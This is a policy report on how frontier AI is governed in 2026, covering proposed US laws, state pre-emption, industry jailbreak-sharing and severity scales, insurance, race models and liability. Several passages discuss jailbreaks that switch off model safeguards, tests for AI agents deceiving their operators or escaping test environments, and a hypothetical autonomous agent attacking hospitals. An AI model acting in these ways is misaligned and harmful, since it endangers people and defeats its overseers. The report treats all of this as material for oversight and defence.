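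On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Even opponents of heavy regulation criticized this. In *Cato’s Londoño*, a press release from the libertarian Cato Institute, analyst Juan Londoño complained that the White House had overlooked a basic question: "What does this regulation aim to achieve?" The release's headline predicted that a voluntary, unpublished framework would not reassure anyone.

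The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

### Four proposals for a federal law

The most developed proposal is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, says the bill resembles the state laws but goes further in two ways. An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which the states leave to the developers. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. State attorneys general could request the incident reports.

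The bill went to two House committees. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter framework in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and outside experts would continue testing afterwards. Of the four proposals, only this one clearly makes passing an audit a condition of release.

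Cantwell has published principles but no bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who said that the penalties were still to be negotiated and might be civil or criminal. The aide also suggested that testing whether AI can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside organisations could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

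A separate group of Senate negotiators has discussed a "duty of care", a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps, a Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover dangers not listed in a statute, but its exact requirements would be unclear until officials or courts had decided some cases. These were accounts of private talks in September, and the negotiators had not introduced a bill.

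Anthropic's own draft bill became public in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. The government could block a model only over a risk that reached the numerical threshold in the state laws. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

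Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, but they would under the FRONTIER Act. To stop a release, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That could be very hard before a model had harmed anyone, when the only evidence might be a few worrying test results. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, circulated an earlier draft of their own in June, a safety group said it too did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

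Any bill will also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks a modest law aimed at the core dangers has the best chance, because members of the incoming Congress want strict rules while the administration prefers light regulation.

### Whether a federal law should override the states

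Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has divided Congress more than any single safety rule. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI calls the proposal "completely unprecedented", because it would have removed a very broad class of state laws and "replaced it with nothing". When Congress deregulated airlines, by comparison, it stopped states from controlling fares and routes but still let them regulate matters like airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage.

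The administration has kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 it created a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 it asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported opposition from activists on the left.

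The Cato Institute objects to state AI laws mainly because of cost and confusion. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) argues that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the state rules. He says experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Kevin Frazier, another Cato scholar, warned that if states keep regulating out of fear, the country's hopes for AI will "drown in red tape".

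The patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk is still small. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet all three deadlines. The remaining burden is mostly separate filings, fees and the Illinois audit. Cato's argument would be stronger if many more states passed laws with different thresholds, or if it were applied to the hundreds of state bills on other uses of AI.

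The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with their own. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for a federal system that includes independent audits. A federal law that merely copied California's would therefore leave the Illinois audit requirement in place unless Congress expressly overrode it.

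The effect of a federal override of state AI laws would depend on how Congress words it. Just Security, an online law journal, examines a test that would override state laws that single out AI. Laws on reporting by frontier developers, or on their liability for catastrophes, would be among the first overridden. Laws that apply to everyone would survive, though the journal warns that courts may interpret the test in ways Congress did not expect. An override would do least damage to safety if the federal replacement were at least as strong as the state laws. If Congress instead relied on the White House's voluntary framework, large developers would lose their only binding American duties specific to catastrophic risk.

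### One cyberattack under each set of rules

Suppose that in mid-2028 an AI agent breaks into a hospital group's network and disables its equipment, injuring 60 patients. The agent runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its developer earns well over $500 million a year. Congress has not passed a federal law.

Before the attack, the developer would have published a framework under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model. In Illinois, an auditor would have begun checking its compliance. None of the three states would have required the model to pass a test of its hacking abilities. The EU would have required the developer to test the model and reduce its risks, and China would have required a security assessment before the developer could offer the service to the public. The US federal government might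 have tried the model for 30 days if the developer had agreed.

The developer's next obligations in the United States depend on how many of the injuries are serious and how closely a human oversaw the agent. The attack counts towards the catastrophic threshold only if more than 50 of the 60 injuries are serious. Even if the patients' injuries were the same, the attack would probably qualify if a criminal gave the agent its target and then left it to work alone, but not if he directed each step himself.

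| Rules | If the agent worked alone and more than 50 injuries were serious | If a hacker directed each step | Who could order the model's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Probably no report | Nobody under SB 53 |
| New York | Tell the financial regulator's AI office within 72 hours | Probably no report | Nobody on safety grounds under the RAISE Act |
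| Illinois | Tell the emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours | Probably no report | Nobody on safety grounds under SB 315 |
| European Union | Tell the AI Office within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, or 15 days for serious injuries alone | The same | European Commission, within the EU |
| China | Report the illegal use to the authorities; the measures set no number of days | The same | Regulators, by suspending the service |

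The exception for directed attacks also affects the emergency deadline. If the agent still had access to other hospitals, a developer in any of the three states would have 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority, but only if the event was a "critical safety incident". If a hacker was directing every step and no other part of that definition applied, these laws would not require the developer to warn anyone, even with more patients in danger. Most companies would presumably call the police anyway.

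The developer would have to report to all three states if it had lost control of the model, or if theft of the model's weights had led to the injuries.

The developer could act fastest, by closing the attacker's account or withdrawing the model. If it refused, American officials would have to use powers outside these state laws. Prosecutors could pursue the hacker, but the model would remain available to others. The June executive order tells the attorney general to prioritize such cases. The federal government could also try export controls again. Under Anthropic's draft bill, 60 injuries would exceed the numerical threshold for blocking a model, but the government would still need to persuade a court that another catastrophe was imminent.

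### Declarations between countries

An attack like this could easily cross borders, and in November 2026 governments made several promises to cooperate. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

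Nothing in the Call is binding, but a company could make the Call's promise of outside testing enforceable by copying it into the framework the company publishes in California. If the company then broke the promise, the state's attorney general could seek a fine.

The United States and China have agreed on even less in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. A dialogue and a channel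 for reporting AI incidents, which the United States had announced in September, may prove more useful in an emergency, but they do not oblige either country to restrict a model.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He has no power to impose one, so it would bind countries only if they ratified a treaty or changed their own laws.

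## What industry bodies do: shared standards, information sharing and insurance

Industry bodies pass on warnings, write shared tests and try to agree on a common minimum for safeguards, because no AI company can do these things alone. A company that discovers a jailbreak can fix its own model, but attackers can try the same jailbreak on other models until those models' developers hear about it. A company can design an excellent safety test, but its score will mean little to outsiders if every rival uses a different test. And a company cannot stop attackers from switching to a competitor's weaker model, however much it spends on its own safeguards.

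Attackers can switch to models with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reported very large differences in the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so it is hard for a company to argue that the standard is technically impossible. However, FAR.AI cannot make anyone adopt it.

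MLCommons, a consortium that writes AI benchmarks, has drafted a shared test for jailbreaks. It measures how often a model responds safely to hazardous prompts with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and calls the difference the "resilience gap". A model that responded safely 95% of the time normally and 70% of the time under attack would have a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap alone can mislead, since a model that went from 60% to 55% would have a gap of only 5 points but be much less safe. Developers can also prepare for attacks that are already public, so a good result is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

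### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum is a non-profit that does not lobby. Its members fund it and their representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It lets them share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one member reports a jailbreak, the others can try it on their own models and train their classifiers to catch it. Members may use the shared information only for safety and security. These narrow terms protect trade secrets and help the companies comply with competition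 law, which limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

The Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also produced guidance and test data for requests about biology and hacking that could be either innocent or dangerous. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credited the arrangement with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of jailbreaks shared or the time members took to fix them, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvements were. The Forum has a good reason not to publish jailbreaks that still work, but a count or an average repair time would help attackers very little.

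The agreement does not cover developers outside the Forum, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with some non-members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors are copying their models by collecting the models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Stopping this could improve safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have wanted to stop the copying anyway.

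The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from the incident reports that laws require. It argues that companies would share less if telling a rival about a flaw created a duty to tell the government. That is probably true, but the separation also means that all the leading companies could know about a serious jailbreak while regulators did not, because a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm would not normally count as a critical safety incident under the state laws.

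A June 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards into five kinds: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave well, detecting and blocking misuse, controlling access, and helping others defend themselves. The report also describes weaknesses in the first two. Removing all the biology that could help an attacker would make a model much less useful for developing vaccines, and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. Developers therefore rely more on protections they apply after release.

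This guidance is voluntary, even for members. To join, a company must publish guidelines on evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, support safety research and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. It must also show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, though it does not need to have delayed one before. The page lists no penalty for a member that later weakens its safeguards. The Forum would have to impose any penalty itself, and its board represents the member companies.

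Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want a stronger body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers to belong. An AI authority could lose any member that disliked its rules unless a similar law required membership.

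### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model after learning of a jailbreak, and the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious it was. Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a pathogen would need a different scale.

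Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Significantly speeds up even expert hackers |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
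| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. In Mitchell's (2026) examples from *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting the model to reproduce a simple database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

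Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

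Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that let attackers run their own code on a vast number of servers. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model in December 2021, when the flaw first became public, and getting the model to find it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. If someone got a model to do the same today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

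Scoring jailbreaks by what they add to existing tools is a sensible way to decide which to fix first, since there is little need for an urgent fix when a jailbreak only does what a free scanner can do. The score is much less useful as a measure of the total danger from AI, because the existing tools include other AI models. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models may score lower. The industry could then have many dangerous models but very few jailbreaks rated severe. The company frameworks that measure uplift against a fixed year avoid this problem, though they are less helpful for deciding what to fix today.

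Another problem is that Anthropic adds the scores, so a well-known trick that gives attackers modest help could get the same total as a secret one that gives experts a great deal of help.

### When companies write the scale

It makes sense for companies to write the first draft, because they see more jailbreaks than anyone else and know how their classifiers work. But Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It had found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, so under its own scale the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal would probably get a low score for capability gain. That score may well be right, but it is also the one a company would prefer if it wanted its model back.

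Anthropic's partners provide some check on this, since Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, so they also lose business when a government withdraws it.

The rule against lowering a score prevents a company from arguing a bad result down afterwards, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes to begin with. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen when FAR.AI reports jailbreaks, but they "contest severity" and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. A common scale would make those disputes more specific, but to settle them, someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring.

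Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), by a security practitioner, proposes handing the scale to a more neutral organisation. It favours OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, which is already developing a scoring system for AI. The writer is a founding member of that project and admits to bias. Staff from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are also founding members, alongside people from US government agencies, so the move would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

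The same critique cites CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams have long used to rate software flaws, as a warning. For years the US government set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, but it has since moved to a method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are using a flaw. A jailbreak score would also leave out context that affects the danger. None of its four axes measures what the model is connected to, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot.

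There may soon be several scales. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating AI jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it proposed its own security guidelines in August, according to *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If each group keeps its own system, companies will be able to pick the one that suits them.

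### Formal standards

Formal standards bodies are slower than company alliances but involve a wider range of people. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025.

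Like the Illinois audit, the certificate covers a company's procedures, not the safety of a particular model. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help with a weapon and no minimum resistance to jailbreaks, so two certified companies could test the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

European standards can have more legal force. When the European Commission has requested a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show why. This "presumption of conformity" spares companies from guessing what a broadly worded law requires, and it gives standards writers considerable power over what the law means in practice. ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry this presumption.

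In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025, partly because companies had no standards to follow, the Commission proposed postponing duties that were due to apply from August 2026.

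Even if these standards had been finished on time, they would have done little about catastrophic risk from frontier models, because the Commission requested them for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Until a suitable standard exists for the most powerful general-purpose models, their developers can use the code of practice to show compliance, although it does not give them the full legal presumption of compliance.

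### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that has to pay for an AI company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful companies less, refuse to cover certain uses, or insist on an audit before it sells a policy. It can do this without a new law, provided the company expects to be liable for the harm.

Insurance discounts for safeguards work best for moderate losses. If a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster, the average cost is $5 million a year. Safeguards that halved the chance would save an insurer $2.5 million a year if it covered the whole loss. If the policy paid at most $300 million, the same safeguards would save the insurer only $150,000 a year, so it would have little reason to offer a larger discount. The rest of the benefit would go to the victims and to whoever else would have paid.

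Insurers also have trouble setting the price. They normally rely on years of claims and on accidents happening separately. But AI catastrophes have no claims history, and thousands of businesses may depend on the same model, so one fault could produce all their claims at once.

In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for losses when an AI tool such as a chatbot performs worse than expected. The same year, another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, set out to combine insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This is close to private regulation, but the company's customers are mainly businesses that build or use agents, not the developers of frontier models.

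Larger insurers, by contrast, were seeking ways to avoid covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion can discourage a business from using AI carelessly, because the business would bear any loss itself. But it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the business's safeguards.

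Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. According to one account in the Financial Times in October 2025, OpenAI had a policy covering AI risks up to $300 million, though another account put the figure much lower. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that the state laws use as a threshold for catastrophe. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. A developer that pays its own claims still has a financial reason to avoid accidents, but no insurer checks its safeguards.

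## Arguments about who should set the rules

The dispute over who should write the rules for AI is largely about knowledge and incentives. Developers know their models best but profit from releasing them. Officials don't profit from releases, but they learn about each model later and from outside the company. Supporters of self-regulation, liability, government regulation and a pause disagree about which of these weaknesses is worse, and about how much time there is to correct a mistake.

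### Company self-rule and the race to be first

Companies usually discover flaws in their own models first and can fix them in hours, while a legislature may need years to respond. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). Two years earlier, he had suggested a licensing agency to the Senate.

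The White House largely accepted the case for letting companies set their own rules on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories and the White House disagreed on how much it settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

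Even companies that want to be careful may have reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

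A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

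s = µ/(en), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams, safety falls to 2/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Halving the enmity brings that chance down to 20%. Each team in the model understands and weighs the danger, but accepts some risk of disaster because more caution would make a rival more likely to win.

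Surprisingly, the race in the model generally becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability. It rises to 33% when each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. It reaches 42% when all capabilities are public, because the size of the leader's lead then limits how safe it can be. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

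This result is about knowing who is ahead, so it applies more to announcing benchmark scores with every release. It is not an argument against sharing jailbreaks or publishing safety frameworks.

The model also leaves out several reasons firms have to be cautious. It has one race and one winner, with no customers who might leave after an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster affects all firms equally in the model. In reality, the firm responsible would probably suffer more than its rivals.

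Later models differ on whether a greater danger would make companies slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. They would all suffer it whoever caused it, so its size does not affect each one's choice between moving first and waiting. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who found that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The answer probably depends largely on whether a company thinks slowing down would prevent a disaster or merely leave someone else to cause it.

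Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the earlier result about information. The results may differ because teams in a single race can use what they know about rivals only to compete, while companies that keep adjusting their speed can also use it to check whether the others have slowed down.

### The offers to slow down, and the antitrust suit

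In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). It argued that one company stopping alone would achieve much less, as it had also argued when it dropped its own pledge to pause.

The race model is not much help in judging that argument, because all the teams in the example above are equally careful. If one of those five teams withdrew, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%, which seems to favour leaving the race. Anthropic's concern, however, is that the careful company would leave and the careless ones would stay.

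A company that makes a conditional offer also gives up nothing until others accept it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take", Outlook Business reported. Sacks objected that a company that compares its product to nuclear weapons and then races ahead is asking the government "to save us from... you".

The idea nevertheless gained support. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had a shared set of safety standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

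Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. That step lets outsiders see what Anthropic is doing but does not oblige it to slow down.

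Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, so that subscribers got less for their money, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs object to an agreement between competitors, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The companies say they need an agreement because each fears that slowing down alone would be useless.

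The complaint relies heavily on public statements, and a court would have to decide whether those amount to an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

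Lawfare describes a more modest remedy. Federal agencies could announce that they will weigh the benefits of honest safety research against its effect on competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. That would probably be enough to protect joint research on safeguards. An agreement to delay products would still be much riskier, because its purpose is to limit competition.

### Liability and the company that cannot pay

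Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm it causes. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, but badly when companies cannot pay or victims cannot trace the harm to its source.

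Shavell expressed this mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. The company instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where q is the chance that victims sue, y is the value of its assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the two formulas are the same. Otherwise the company takes too little care.

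If an AI company has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected loss is $1 billion, so society would gain from a $500 million precaution that removed the risk. But a company with $50 billion in assets can lose only $50 billion, which makes its own expected loss $50 million, and it will refuse to spend $500 million to avoid that. The precaution would pay for itself for the company only if it had at least $500 billion to lose.

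The largest developers may be able to pay the damages from some disasters. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) treats the inability to pay as mainly a problem of small firms, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its owners could lose all of that in a disaster, so they would have reason to pay for precautions. But some disasters would cost far more than any AI company could pay. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages from an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would be $10 trillion.

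One reply is to require developers to buy insurance for losses they cannot cover themselves. In the example, though, the precaution would be worth its cost to the company and its insurer only if they were together liable for at least $500 billion. Insurers are unlikely to sell a policy that large, since developers already struggle to buy far smaller ones.

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, when a company causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

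Suppose the company in the example also has a 10% chance of a smaller accident from the same fault. Its owners currently ignore $950 million of the expected harm from the catastrophe. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion for the smaller accident would offset this by adding $950 million (10% of $9.5 billion) to the company's expected costs. The company could afford the damages and would have good reason to buy the precaution.

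A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had not happened, and experts on each side would offer very different figures. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation will be constitutional. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need new legislation. It would also fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

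Shavell concluded that a combination of liability and regulation is usually best. A regulator who cannot see each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Liability can then push the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. But if companies could pay for only a tiny share of the harm, liability adds nothing to regulation. For AI, this suggests relying on liability for moderate accidents and on regulation for the largest ones.

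### Licences and outside audits

Licensing lets an official block a release before anyone is hurt, whether or not the developer could pay for the damage. It can also reduce the pressure to cut safety to get ahead of rivals. If an authority required every team in the race model to keep its safety at 0.9 or higher, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, even with five hostile teams. No team would fall behind by meeting this minimum, because its rivals would have to meet it too.

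In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of models' abilities in hacking, biological weapons and automating AI research, and of their potential to escape control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI also wants a single federal safety regime in which the best testers examine the most capable models.

The regulator in the race model can measure safety exactly, but a real one has to infer it from tests that may miss dangerous abilities. Outside audits can help, because an auditor may have skills that a government department lacks. Amodei's embedded evaluators would learn more, as some banking supervisors do by working alongside a bank's staff. But evaluators who work inside a company every day and depend on its cooperation may come to see its problems as the company does.

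Regulation can end up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1971. Large companies have more money for lobbying, and they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales. A $20 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. American state laws partly address this concern by exempting smaller developers from most requirements.

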